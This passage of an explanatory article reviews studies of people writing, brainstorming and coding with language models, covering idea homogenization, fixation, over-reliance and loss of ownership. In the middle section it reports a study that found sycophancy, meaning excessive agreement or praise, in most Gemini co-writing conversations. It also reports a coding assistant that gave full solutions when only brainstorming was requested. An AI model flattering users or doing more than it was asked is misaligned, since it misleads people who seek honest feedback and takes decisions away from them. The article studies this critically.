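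This time, the suggestion mode led to much more diverse ideas than the model's rewrite (d = 1.04), though it still didn't improve quality. Maier and colleagues think that inventing a product made people consider what students need, so they used the suggestions as inspiration instead of just adopting them. If so, the same way of working can make ideas more or less alike depending on how much people contribute themselves.

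The second experiment also tested a new model-led mode. GPT-4.1 offered three alternatives based on the person's idea, and the person chose one and could edit it. GPT-4.1 then offered two more developed versions, and the person could take one or keep the earlier choice. Ideas from this mode were better than those of people working alone (d = 0.39) and about as diverse as those from the question mode.

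However, people felt much less ownership of them. The gap in ownership between this mode and the question mode was 1.33, compared with 0.49 for the single rewrite. This may be because a rewrite is still a version of the person's own idea, while picking an alternative replaces it. If so, people lose more ownership by giving up the core idea than by giving up the writing, even when they make more choices along the way. The two modes also differed in how long they took and how much text people had to read, so this explanation is tentative.

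Higher ratings didn't always make people want the product. The student raters also scored how likely they would be to buy each product, from 1 to 7. The averages were 2.51 with questions, 2.50 with the multi-step mode, 2.34 with no AI and 2.24 with the single rewrite. Maier and colleagues write that the single rewrite's higher quality carried over to people's willingness to buy, but its products averaged lower than those made with no AI.

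GPT-4.1 is well behind current models. A stronger model would probably produce better ideas when it leads, but not necessarily more varied ones. If thousands of people give the same model similar instructions, they could all get excellent ideas that are much alike.

### Fixation and when to ask for help

Maier and colleagues think fixation may explain why the suggestions had so little effect. A finished example leaves people nothing to work out, while an open question is ambiguous enough to lead different people in different directions.

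Fixation can happen without AI. When people brainstorm, each idea reminds them of related ones, so an example makes some ideas easier to find and can draw attention away from the rest. Someone who has just read about using car cameras to spot burglars will easily think of three more security systems, but may never think of wildlife photography. Kohn and Smith found that people produced a narrower range of ideas when they saw other people's ideas while brainstorming. But Kulkarni and colleagues found that seeing examples early and repeatedly improved creative work.

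Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, tested whether it is better to think alone before using a model. They asked 60 people for arguments to support a health claim, for example that putting urine on a jellyfish sting can make the pain worse. The arguments only had to be logical, not factually correct. Half the participants could use GPT-4 from the start. The others had to write at least three ideas of their own first.

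The clearest difference was in how much people's ideas overlapped with the model's. The overlap score was 0.90 for people who had GPT-4 from the start and 0.65 for those who thought alone first (d = 0.75). People who thought alone first also wrote more ideas, 5.6 on average compared with 3.9, but this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.063).

Qin and colleagues interpret the overlap as fixation, but part of it follows from the study's design. The people who started alone wrote at least three ideas before seeing anything from GPT-4, so they couldn't have taken those ideas from it. To test whether thinking alone first protects people from fixation later, the researchers would have to look only at the ideas participants wrote once the model was available.

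Qin and colleagues also measured how similar each person's ideas were to one another, which is a more direct sign of fixation, and found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.189). Their experiment is therefore good evidence that people take more from a model when they start with it, but weaker evidence that starting with it narrows their thinking.

People who started with the model also reported less ownership of the work (3.97 against 4.99 on a seven-point scale) and less autonomy. Their confidence in their own creativity fell from 5.09 before the task to 4.63 afterwards, while it barely changed for those who started alone. One person who had GPT-4 from the beginning said, "I didn't feel like I was writing the essay at all."

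Ines falls between the two groups, because she wrote her premise alone but asked for the plot before trying out any explanations herself.

### Finished sentences and open questions in a story

*Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tsinghua University, compared similar kinds of help for people outlining stories. The AI was proactive, meaning it offered suggestions without being asked.

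Thirty people interested in fiction took part in pairs. One person in each pair wrote while the other secretly helped to run the AI, a setup researchers call a Wizard of Oz study. DeepSeek-V3 drafted suggestions every few seconds while the text was changing, and the hidden "wizard" decided which to send and when. The wizard could see the writer's face and screen and hear them think aloud. Wizards could also edit the drafts, but rarely did.

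Each writer had two 45-minute sessions. In one, the AI offered a next sentence that the writer could add to the story with a click. Like the rewrites in the car experiment, these sentences were ready to accept. In the other session, the AI asked questions that suggested where the plot might go, which the writer had to think about and turn into text.

Writers reported more autonomy and ownership with the questions. They also said the AI had contributed less, and they felt more mental demand and time pressure. These results agree with Maier and colleagues' findings, although only 15 people wrote stories and the researchers report no outside ratings of quality.

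One writer said the questions felt like a friend suggesting ideas, while the finished sentences were "a very useful tool". Another said the questions were more like a friend because they gave indirect hints. In this study, writers had more autonomy with the help that seemed more like a partner, which is the opposite of what we would expect if human-like features lead to over-reliance. These are only two people's remarks, but they suggest that how the model helps may matter more than whether it seems like a partner.

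Not every writer welcomed the questions. One said they had to understand the AI's storyline before they could fit it into their own, which broke their train of thought. Another said about 90% of the questions suggested a twist, but came after the writer had passed the point where it would have fitted. One felt more in control with the finished sentences, perhaps because it is easy to see how a sentence would change a story and reject it.

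Yin, Wu and colleagues also conclude that the AI helped people recover when they were stuck. Writers typed at about 1.2 times their average speed after a suggestion, and eight of the 15 said the AI was especially useful when they were blocked. The typing speeds are weak evidence, because wizards looked for pauses and frowns when deciding when to step in, and a writer who has paused will usually start typing again anyway. The study had no sessions without suggestions for comparison, so it can't show how much sooner the AI got writers typing again.

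The researchers suggest that writers can take a lot from an AI and still feel in control if the AI mainly sparks ideas that the writers then develop. To measure this, they estimated how much new vocabulary writers introduced after each suggestion and compared it with how closely their text resembled the suggestion. In sessions with a lot of new vocabulary and little resemblance, writers tended to report both high autonomy and a large contribution from the AI.

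The explanation is plausible, but the measure used here, like the overlap measure in the Venice experiment, can't separate ideas from their wording. One writer in the study gave a simpler explanation, saying they felt ownership of text the AI had partly written because the core creative direction hadn't changed.

### Comparing an AI partner with a human one

The comparisons so far have been between different ways of using a model, or between using one and working alone. Someone who calls a chatbot a partner might reasonably ask how it compares with a human partner.

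People who used ChatGPT generated fewer unique ideas than people who worked with other humans, according to the Shelbyville Times-Gazette's summary of an article by Clin Lai and Roger Beaty. The website The Conversation published the article in October 2026, and the Times-Gazette reprinted it as *AI may quickly generate ideas*. The research first appeared as a preprint, *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, and the journal *Computers in Human Behavior* has accepted it.

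Lai, Beaty and their colleagues randomly assigned people to work with another person (68 pairs) or with the AI (72 people). Participants took turns with their partner listing unusual uses for everyday objects, and also wrote short stories. Lai and Beaty give figures for the lists in a Penn State interview, McAuliffe's *Q&A* (2026).

People working with AI produced more ideas in total than human pairs, about 12 uses per object compared with about 10, but their ideas were more alike. The ideas of human pairs also became more varied as they went on, to a greater degree than those of people working with AI. Even when the researchers left out the partner's contributions, people had more varied ideas if their partner was human.

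The AI pairs' apparent advantage in originality disappeared once the researchers accounted for the length of the ideas. The AI's ideas were about 13 words long, and people's were about three. The result therefore offers stronger support for the claim that human pairs have more varied ideas than for the claim that each of their ideas is more original.

Length caused a similar problem in an experiment by Tang and colleagues, which Dolan (2025) describes in *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds*. In the experiment, 202 students in Germany did creative tasks with another person, with ChatGPT or with Google. On the divergent thinking tasks, human judges rated the human pairs' ideas the most original. An automated system gave higher scores to the ideas people had with ChatGPT, but only because they were longer. The raters in the car experiment were told to ignore length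 and style, but this may be hard when one idea is a neat paragraph and the next is a hurried note.

Tang and colleagues found no meaningful difference in performance between the students who used ChatGPT and those who used Google. But students who used Google generally saw themselves as the main source of the ideas, while those who used ChatGPT thought the AI had done most of the creative work. None of the groups differed significantly on a problem-solving task, where students had to develop a useful solution, so the advantage of a human partner may be limited to coming up with ideas.

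Lai suggests that people may have been less engaged when they worked with the AI, but calls this an interpretation. Beaty says that people draw on their own unusual experiences, while a language model's training makes it predictable.

Another, simpler reason to expect more similar ideas in the AI group is that everyone in it worked with the same chatbot, while the human pairs had 68 different sets of partners. If one very talkative person had brainstormed with all 72 people in the AI group, their ideas would probably have been more alike too. Sharing a chatbot could affect even the ideas people wrote themselves, since they were all responding to its suggestions.

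If ideas become more alike because people share the same AI partner, making the AI's contributions more varied should help. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect* (2026) supports this. The researchers used ten AI personas to generate 300 story plots, then had people write stories with or without access to them. Stories by people who had seen the plots were as diverse as stories by people who hadn't.

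Instructions to the person can help as well. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How human-AI interaction becomes more creative* (2025) describes research in which people and AI didn't become more creative together just by working through more rounds, but did when people had instructions on how to develop ideas jointly. Having an AI in a group also doesn't have to make everyone think alike. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups that mixed people and AI did best on a creative search task while keeping their ideas diverse.

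More varied plots would help the judges of Ines's competition, who would read fewer stories about debt. They wouldn't change much for Ines, who sees only her own story. Even a plot that nobody else has could still have come from the model rather than from her.

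## How accepting suggestions turns into over-reliance

In a quiz, over-reliance means accepting wrong answers, and researchers can measure how often people do it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) puts the risk of relying on a wrong but confidently worded answer at nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

A story has no correct version, so we can't say that people in Maier and colleagues' experiment made a mistake, even when they accepted the model's rewrite without adding to it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) acknowledges that open-ended tasks have no correct level of reliance. It suggests measuring whether people reach their goals, how they are doing and how they behave afterwards, sometimes days or weeks later.

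Counting accepted suggestions doesn't show whether a writer relies too much on AI. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) cites earlier research in which writers accepted 72.3% of the suggestions they asked for but wrote 72.6% of the final text themselves. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) use "adoption" for AI output that ends up in a person's writing and "overreliance" for the broader concern. They note that writing more like a good AI may sometimes be an advantage.

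### Three tests that can disagree

There are at least three ways to test for over-reliance in creative work:

- A withdrawal test asks whether people do worse without the model than they would have done if they had never used it.
- A control test asks whether they give up decisions that they say they want to make.
- A checking test asks whether they have stopped evaluating what the model offers.

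Suppose Ines writes a story every month for a year and gets all her plots from the chatbot. She is happy with this because she writes for the pleasure of the sentences. She also reads each plot sceptically and rejects most of them, so she passes both the control test and the checking test. But when she loses her internet connection for a weekend, she finds that she can no longer plot a story herself, which makes her over-reliant by the withdrawal test.

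On the night of the ferry story, she would have got different results. Borrowing one plot probably didn't damage her ability to think of others. But she failed the checking test, because she typed "ok, go on" without comparing the debt with anything else. Her result on the control test depends on whether she wanted the plot to be her own, and nobody asked her that.

The control test comes closest to the idea of depending on a model more than serves one's own aims. But it only works if people know what they want and say so, and they may not know until they read the finished story.

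### Why choosing is easier than composing

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when sharing it with others. People may feel that their contribution isn't needed, or that nobody will notice if they do less. A writer whose chatbot produces a decent scene in seconds could easily feel that her attempt isn't needed. But she can't go unnoticed among other contributors, because hers is the only name on the story.

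There is little direct evidence of social loafing with chatbots. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (Mikeda, 2026) cites an experiment by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski in which people took 48% of the responsibility for ideas they came up with using ChatGPT, compared with 64% in the control condition. The lower figure might be a sign of loafing, or it might accurately reflect who did the work. People may not slack off much when a bonus is at stake. In Jo and Raghavan's story experiment, writers with AI spent an average of 18.6 minutes writing, compared with 20.6 minutes for those without it.

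Even a writer who is trying hard may find it easier to accept a suggestion than to invent one. Inventing a reason for the dead man to be on the ferry requires Ines to think of several and work out what each would do to the story, but she can accept the chatbot's reason just by deciding that it's good enough.

Complete suggestions probably make over-reliance worse. Welzel and Vincent asked 47 people to do an analytical task and a creative task about a short story by O. Henry. The AI gave a full answer for the analytical task, but key points and a structure for the creative one. People's writing resembled the AI's more when they had seen a full answer. But the type of help changed along with the type of task, so either could explain the difference.

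### Programmers and the path of least resistance

In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026) watched 20 programming students each solve two problems with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant running on GPT-4.1, and two with no outside help. One problem in each pair required an efficient algorithm, and the other required designing an application or feature.

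Participants explained their thinking aloud, and every five minutes a pop-up prompted them to report whether they had experienced an "aha" moment. The researchers counted a moment only if both the participant and an observer confirmed it.

With the assistant, people generated ideas less often, spent less time doing so and had fewer "aha" moments. But raters judged 32 of the 40 assisted programs correct, compared with 18 of the 40 unassisted ones, so using the assistant was a sensible way to complete the task.

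The interviews are more worrying. Many participants disliked no longer feeling that the ideas were theirs, but even some who felt able to come up with their own relied heavily on the assistant. One described feeling pressure to give up and ask for an answer, because "I could just stop thinking at any moment." Another had a creative idea but dropped it when the problem looked like too much effort. These people seem to have failed the control test, although the guideline of 15 minutes per task put them under some time pressure.

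Participants also complained that the assistant did more than they asked. When they asked for help brainstorming, it gave them a complete solution, and several found it easier to accept that solution than to reshape it into what they had in mind. Some lost track of where their ideas had come from. They had started with a clear direction and ended up with a different one without noticing when it changed.

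How people used the assistant seems to have affected how many insights they had. Eight participants who came up with the ideas themselves and had the assistant write the code had 49 "aha" moments in total, or about six each. Five who relied on the assistant at every stage had seven in total, and three who let it supply both the ideas and the code had four. But participants chose how to work, and someone who loves puzzles would probably choose to come up with the ideas and have more insights anyway.

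The three who handed over the ideas left most of the thinking to the model but still tested the results carefully. One said, "I didn't have to think about anything," but checked whether the output matched what the task required. Such checking is easier in programming than in fiction, because a programmer can run the code to see if it works, and a writer can't test a plot that way.

Fewer "aha" moments with the assistant don't prove over-reliance, because insight often comes after being stuck, and the assistant kept people from getting stuck. The unassisted sessions were also harder than ordinary programming without AI, since participants couldn't search the web.

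### Checking for quality but not originality

A programmer can confirm that her code runs without knowing whether everyone else has written the same thing. Mikeda proposes a theory, called selective metacognitive adaptation, of why people who use AI regularly might neglect to check the latter. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, which includes deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing. According to the theory, regular AI users get better at the skills that a chat interface rewards and neglect the rest, rather than thinking less overall.

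| Skill | When people need it | Expected effect of regular AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what they want | Before using the AI | They often skip it |
| Exploring several directions | Before using the AI | They do less of it |
| Predicting how the AI will respond | During the session | They get better at it |
| Steering and refining the output | During the session | They get better at it |
| Judging originality | During and after the session | They get little practice or support |
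| Learning from the experience | After the session | They often skip it |

If Mikeda is right, Ines will learn which prompts produce a tight plot and will quickly spot a clumsy sentence. But she won't get better at telling whether a plot is original, because she can't see what the chatbot has suggested to other people. She could feel increasingly skilled while her stories become more like everyone else's.

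The theory is plausible but untested. Mikeda built it from studies of quite different tasks and treats the effects in the table as hypotheses. Some of the evidence also doesn't fit. Prompt writing is one of the skills that should improve, but Jo and Raghavan found no sign that experienced users wrote more sophisticated prompts.

*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) provides another partial test. For a week, 61 students listed unusual uses for everyday objects and picked their most creative idea each day. About half used ChatGPT on the middle five days. On most days, the ChatGPT users were about as good as the other students at picking the idea that raters had scored highest, so using it didn't noticeably harm their judgement, at least within a week. However, the students only compared ideas on their own lists, while Mikeda's concern is whether people can tell that others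 would have come up with the same idea.

### When the model agrees with everything

The model's behaviour can also make suggestions harder to evaluate or reject. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, Li, Qu and Chang (2026) looked for "dark patterns" in co-writing, subtle model behaviours that can suppress or distort the creative process. The two that matter most for over-reliance are sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or praise, and anchoring, in which the model sticks too closely to earlier ideas or genre conventions. Anchoring resembles fixation, but it occurs in the model's output rather than in the writer's thinking.

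The researchers held 24 conversations with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one for each combination of four literary forms and six topics, such as a folktale about a serial killer or a poem about making breakfast. In every conversation, they sent one scripted message to provoke each behaviour. To provoke sycophancy, they said they were thinking of brushing their teeth with soda and asked whether this was creative. To provoke anchoring, they told the model to stop and do something completely different.

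All three researchers then marked whether each behaviour was present, and a majority vote decided. They found sycophancy in 22 of the 24 conversations (91.7%) and anchoring in 10 (41.7%). Anchoring was most common in folktales, where it appeared in five of six conversations. Unrequested moral lessons, softened language and repetitive replies were less common than anchoring.

The raters hardly agreed on sycophancy beyond what chance would produce, which makes the alarming figure for it less reliable. Their agreement score was 0.11, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The score is low partly because they nearly always said yes. If two people each say yes nine times out of ten at random, they will agree 82% of the time, which leaves little room to do better. It's also hard to say when encouragement becomes excessive. Agreement on anchoring was higher, at 0.39,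 but still only fair.

Li, Qu and Chang describe the study as exploratory. They tested one model, wrote the provocative messages themselves and rated the replies themselves. An odd remark about toothpaste is also a poor substitute for a writer's question about her story's ending. No writers took part, so the study shows how a model can behave but not whether that behavior makes anyone over-reliant.

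A chatbot that praises all of a writer's ideas may encourage her to keep them, so sycophancy wouldn't necessarily make her give up the lead. It becomes a problem when she uses the chatbot to check her work. If Ines asks whether the debt is a good twist and the chatbot says yes to almost everything, she learns little from the answer but may feel that she has had a second opinion.

Anchoring makes it harder to reject an idea. Ines might ask for a completely different explanation from the debt and get a blackmail plot that is still about money. After a few such attempts, she may settle for the debt because she thinks she has explored the alternatives. She would probably do better to start a new chat that never mentions the debt.

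### What happens when the model is gone

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 1,100 people, that used withdrawal tests on creative tasks.

In the first experiment, 460 people listed creative uses for three objects. Some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, some saw seven general strategies for finding ideas, and the rest had no help. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute as a distraction, before listing uses for a new object on their own. People who had seen strategies came up with less original ideas than people who had had no help (p = 0.009). Those who had seen finished ideas did not differ significantly from either group.

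In the second experiment, 640 people solved puzzles in which they had to find a word that connects three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". GPT-4o gave some of them the answers and others related words as hints. When they later worked alone, the people who had received hints scored 10.6 percentage points lower than those who had never had help. Again, the people who had received answers showed no significant drop.

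It's surprising that coaching did more harm than answers, because Maier and colleagues found that questions improved people's ideas. Their questions responded to each person's idea, and people still had the model's help when they wrote the final version. Kumar and colleagues instead gave everyone a fixed list to read under time pressure. They suggest that reading all the guidance may have tired people, or that people may have become dependent on it.

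People also seem to have made little use of the finished ideas. Those ideas scored 3.25 for originality on a five-point scale, while the ones people submitted after seeing them scored nearly half a point lower. If people weren't relying on the model, losing it could hardly have hurt them. The word puzzles are a better test because people did use the answers, but they had help with only three puzzles.

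Liu, Zhou and colleagues gave students more time to become dependent on ChatGPT. On the last day with ChatGPT, the total novelty score of a student's ideas averaged 39.8, compared with 14.8 for students working alone. The score added up the ratings of all of a student's ideas, so longer lists scored higher. The next day, without ChatGPT, the first group's average fell to 17.6, while the other group averaged 13.0. The ChatGPT users had lost their advantage but hadn't become worse than the students who never used it.

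The two groups' ideas had been equally varied at the start, but after 30 days the former ChatGPT users' ideas were still more alike, with an average similarity of 0.39 compared with 0.33 among the others. The students who had used ChatGPT may have picked up the same habits from it. However, the 30-day result comes from a single task about uses for a sponge, so it needs replicating.

The evidence of harm is stronger outside creative work. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on fractions and reading comprehension with 1,222 people. In the second, participants solved 11 fraction problems with or without GPT-5. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the others. Among the GPT-5 users, those who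 said they had mainly asked for answers averaged 65%, and those who said they had asked for hints or clarification averaged 76%. But people chose how to use GPT-5, so the way they used it may not explain this difference.

In the first experiment, people who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems (20% compared with 11%). In the second experiment, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

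These results may reflect missed practice more than lost ability, since people without AI had just attempted 11 problems by themselves. Missed practice still matters to a writer who wants to get better at plotting, because she loses a chance to learn each time a chatbot works out a plot for her.

Other experiments found no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used an assistant did no worse when they answered follow-up questions without it, and less-educated participants did modestly better. But the questions were about the problem they had just worked on, so the result shows only that they remembered it and doesn't show whether they could solve a new one.

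*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a game experiment in which AI help gave players no reliable advantage after it was removed. The players who did best with the AI tended to do worse without it. Players who often thought aloud to the AI did better afterward than people who had never had help. This could mean that explaining their reasoning helped them learn, or that better players explain more.

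Most of this help lasted only minutes or a few days. Mikeda cites a four-month study by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who had relied on AI couldn't match the control group after losing access to it, but Liu, Christian and colleagues count that study among those with small samples. Gupta and Shabista (2026) hypothesize in *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis* that sustained help could wear away people's ability to generate ideas.

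### How often people cede their judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, looked for over-reliance in real conversations. The researchers used Claude to analyse 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to hand over decisions that depend on personal values.

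Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. When the researchers included moderate cases, the share with any of the three risks rose to about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but stayed below 1% in software development.

These figures describe risks, not proven harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted and later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". These people failed the control test. The true share is probably higher, because most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

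The study can't show how often fiction writers rely too much on a model. Its rating scale treats help with low-stakes tasks as harmless, so it would usually not count someone who lets Claude plot a short story. A love letter has higher stakes because it could damage a relationship.

Among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more positive ratings than average. People can therefore be pleased with a conversation they might later regret, so a writer's satisfaction at the end of a session is weak evidence that she relied on the model sensibly. Sharma and colleagues add that some people may simply want to defer to the model.

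They also rated how far users treated Claude as an authority. Users who treated it as a peer or a tool got the lowest rating. Those who placed its judgement above their own got higher ratings, and their conversations generally carried more risk. This is only an association, but it suggests that treating a chatbot as a partner may matter less for risk than believing it knows better.

### When relying on the model is a sound choice

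Relying heavily on a model can be reasonable if it does the parts a person doesn't care about. The programmers with the most "aha" moments had the model write a lot of their code. One wanted to "get the mundane stuff out of the way" so that typing didn't interrupt his thinking. Writers could likewise hand over whichever part matters least to them.

Losing a skill isn't always a problem either. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. They consider losing a skill harmful only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. By that standard, Ines can fail the withdrawal test and still be using the chatbot sensibly.

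This argument works best when the parts of a task are separate, as typing is from designing an algorithm, but the parts of a story often aren't. If a writer hands over the plot because she only cares about her characters, the plot may end up determining what her characters are like. She may also need some skill at plotting to judge the plots she gets. If Ines hasn't worked out a plot herself for years, she might not notice that the inspector would never have guaranteed the loan.

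## Ownership, control and motivation after working with a model

Ines will put her own name on her competition entry even if the story no longer feels like hers. Experiments suggest that many people would do the same, and that how much control people feel over a text only roughly predicts how much they feel they own it.

### Signing a text that belongs to someone else

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments that measured ownership, sense of control and authorship claims separately. In the first, run in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, 30 people each made four postcards from New York to a friend and posted them on a blog-style website. They wrote one postcard themselves and used text from GPT-3 for the other three. They could change up to 30 words of one GPT-3 text, chose another from a set of three, and had to use the last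 as it was.

For each postcard, people marked a point on a line between "me" and "AI" to show who the text should belong to, who had controlled its content and who had taken the lead. They also filled in a free-text author field on the website.

In a study by Draxler and colleagues, people mostly thought the postcards written with GPT-3 belonged to the AI. But for each of the three methods of using the model, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned AI in the author field. The researchers call this the AI ghostwriter effect, because human ghostwriters also go without credit.

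Control and ownership also came apart. People felt more in control when they edited a postcard than when they picked one or simply received it, yet they didn't feel significantly more ownership. Across the postcards, people who felt more in control did tend to feel more ownership, but the link was weak. After accounting for the method, each extra 10 points of control went with about 2 points of ownership, on scales 100 points wide. (With only 30 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of editing on ownership.)

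The effect may have less to do with authorship than its name suggests. People normally sign a postcard to show who sent it, so a friend might be confused by one signed "GPT-3". The ownership question asked who the text *should* belong to, which is closer to a judgement about fairness than a feeling of ownership. Some participants also had social reasons for not crediting the AI. One thought friends would be offended "if they thought I couldn't be bothered" to write. Of the 30 participants, 17 said that labelling AI text shouldn't be mandatory.

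The gap between who people feel owns a text and whom they credit for it also appears when they think the ghostwriter is human. In the second experiment, 96 people each posted one postcard they believed an AI had written and one they believed was by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. GPT-3 had written both. People felt that Sasha had a stronger claim to the text than the AI did, and the gap was larger for Sasha.

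These results are dated, because Draxler and colleagues collected their data before journals such as *Nature* had published rules on crediting AI, and half of the people in the first experiment had never used auto-completion to write a text. Someone who leaves a chatbot off a byline today is more likely to know that readers might object.

### Writing first or editing afterwards

Later experiments have compared ways of sharing the work. In *Between the Spark and the System*, Zwingmann, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people in the UK to act as journalists and produce a short article about either pineapple on pizza or the teacher shortage. Half wrote the article themselves and could then have GPT-4o mini revise it, which the researchers call augmentation. The other half gave the model a title and some keywords, then edited the draft it produced, which they call automation.

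People who wrote first rated their ownership of the article at 5.45 out of 7, compared with 3.97 for those who edited the model's draft, a large difference (d ≈ 1.0). They also identified more with the role of journalist (5.14 against 4.37). The researchers argue that ownership explains this second difference. In their statistical model, the way of working had no remaining link with role identity once they controlled for ownership.

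This argument is weaker than the basic result. People answered both sets of questions at the same point, so enjoying playing a journalist may have made them feel more ownership. The two questionnaires also overlap, as both include questions about pride. One ownership question was whether the article felt like "a product of my own efforts", which is close to asking who wrote it.

The topic made less difference than the researchers expected. People found the teacher shortage a more meaningful topic than pizza, but handing over the first draft reduced their sense of ownership about as much for both. Perhaps the study, with a median length of 11 minutes, was too short for people to get very attached to an article.

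This experiment can't show whether writing first preserves as much ownership as writing alone, because everyone in it used AI. The management researcher Yidan Yin and three colleagues made that comparison in a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*. According to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, they gave about 270 professionals writing tasks like those in their jobs. Some wrote without AI, some used it to work on their own ideas, and some had to copy and paste its answers.

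Copying and pasting from the AI lowered people's sense of ownership by nearly 20% compared with writing alone. It also lowered their confidence in their abilities, and how meaningful the work felt, by nearly 10%. People who had worked on their own ideas with the AI gave about the same ratings as those who had written alone. Because people were randomly assigned to these groups, this is good evidence that the way they use AI matters. But the people who pasted had been told to, and someone who chooses to paste a routine announcement may not feel any loss.

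Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, ran a similar comparison for fiction. In their experiment, 285 students wrote a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on the next. They had been randomly assigned to one of three groups:

- In the first group, the AI did everything from the idea to the editing. Students could accept or reject what it produced, but had instructions not to offer any ideas.
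- In the second, students came up with the idea and the outline alone. The AI then wrote and edited the story, subject to their approval.
- In the third, students and the AI worked together throughout.

Students in the first group were less satisfied than the others. One felt "super removed from the content of the story". The group's rating of the process's flexibility fell from 5.10 without AI to 4.31 with it, but this change didn't differ significantly from those in the other groups.

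Hosanagar and Ahn also had a language model sort 270 of the students' written reflections by theme. The first group expressed less pride in their stories than the other two, but the groups differed less in how often they complained of losing authorship or their voice. One student who had done the planning still said of the AI's draft, "it just didn't have my voice."

The difference in pride is uncertain because it narrowly misses statistical significance after the usual correction for testing ten themes at once. Raters also thought the first group's stories were worse than those of the group that worked with the AI throughout, so some of the students may have been less proud because they could see that their story was worse.

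The clearest difference was that students who could only approve the AI's work wrote less often about having a partnership with it, and this result did survive the correction. The AI led the work most in this group, so its leading doesn't seem to be why people see a chatbot as a partner. Students seem to have needed a real part in the story before they saw the AI that way.

### Whether ownership is just a reward for effort

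People who stay active when working with AI also tend to put in more effort, and people often value things more when they've put more effort into them, which psychologists sometimes call the IKEA effect. Perhaps active work protects their sense of ownership only because it takes more effort.

*Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024) offers the best evidence on this. In its first experiment, 31 people each produced four stories of 150 to 200 words that had to include three given nouns. They wrote one story themselves. For each of the other three, they wrote a prompt of a set length, and GPT-3.5 turned it into a story they couldn't edit. They then rated ownership, effort and mental demand from 1 to 7.

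| What people wrote | Ownership | Effort | Mental demand | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt of 3 words | 1.80 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 5.3 |
| A prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | 3.39 | 2.68 | 3.9 |
| A prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 3.94 | 3.90 | 8.4 |
| The story itself | 6.29 | 4.35 | 4.10 | 9.5 |

Longer prompts led to more ownership. Effort seems to be part of the reason, because people who reported more effort also tended to feel more ownership. But the difference between the last two rows is hard to explain by effort alone. Writing the longest prompt took almost as long as writing the story and was not significantly less effortful or mentally demanding, yet people rated their ownership 1.7 points lower when they wrote the prompt.

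The obvious difference is that GPT-3.5 had replaced the participants' sentences. Many of the longer prompts were practically stories already. Of the 62 prompts with at least 50 words, 25 contained only plot. One participant noticed that the model's version was "almost the same as mine", but that similarity was evidently not enough to make the story feel like their own.

The second experiment, with 34 new participants, supports the same conclusion. Joshi and Vogel raised the minimum prompt length from 150 words to 175 and then to 200, but ownership ratings stayed at about 4.6, compared with 6.19 when people wrote the story themselves. Even at the 200-word minimum, when people had to type at least as many words as the finished story could contain, they felt that it was less theirs. Effort ratings did not differ meaningfully this time, so effort can't explain the gap.

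Other evidence suggests that people care who wrote the sentences. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes earlier research in which AI suggestions lowered writers' sense of ownership, and whole-paragraph suggestions lowered it more than single-sentence ones.

Effort may still matter. Ownership rose most between 3-word prompts and the next length up, and effort also rose sharply there. But people who wrote more also put more of their plot into the prompt and got back a story closer to what they had in mind, so Joshi and Vogel's results can't separate the effect of effort from the effect of influence over the story. To test them separately, researchers could have everyone write an outline of the same length, then vary how closely the model follows it. If only effort matters, people should feel as much ownership of a story that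 ignores half their outline as of one that follows it closely.

Joshi and Vogel also tried to encourage longer prompts by making people hold down the submit button if they hadn't written much. This roughly doubled prompt length, but the experiment wasn't designed to test whether people felt more ownership as a result.

Their participants supplied the plot and let the model write the sentences, while Ines did the reverse. She might therefore feel more ownership than they did, although Maier and colleagues found an especially large loss of ownership when people replaced their own idea with one of the model's.

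### Going back to working alone

The effects of using AI can outlast the task. Wu and colleagues ran four experiments, with more than 3,500 people in total, on ordinary work such as drafting emails, brainstorming and writing Facebook posts. Some participants used ChatGPT for the first task and then did the second without it (Fortune, 2025).

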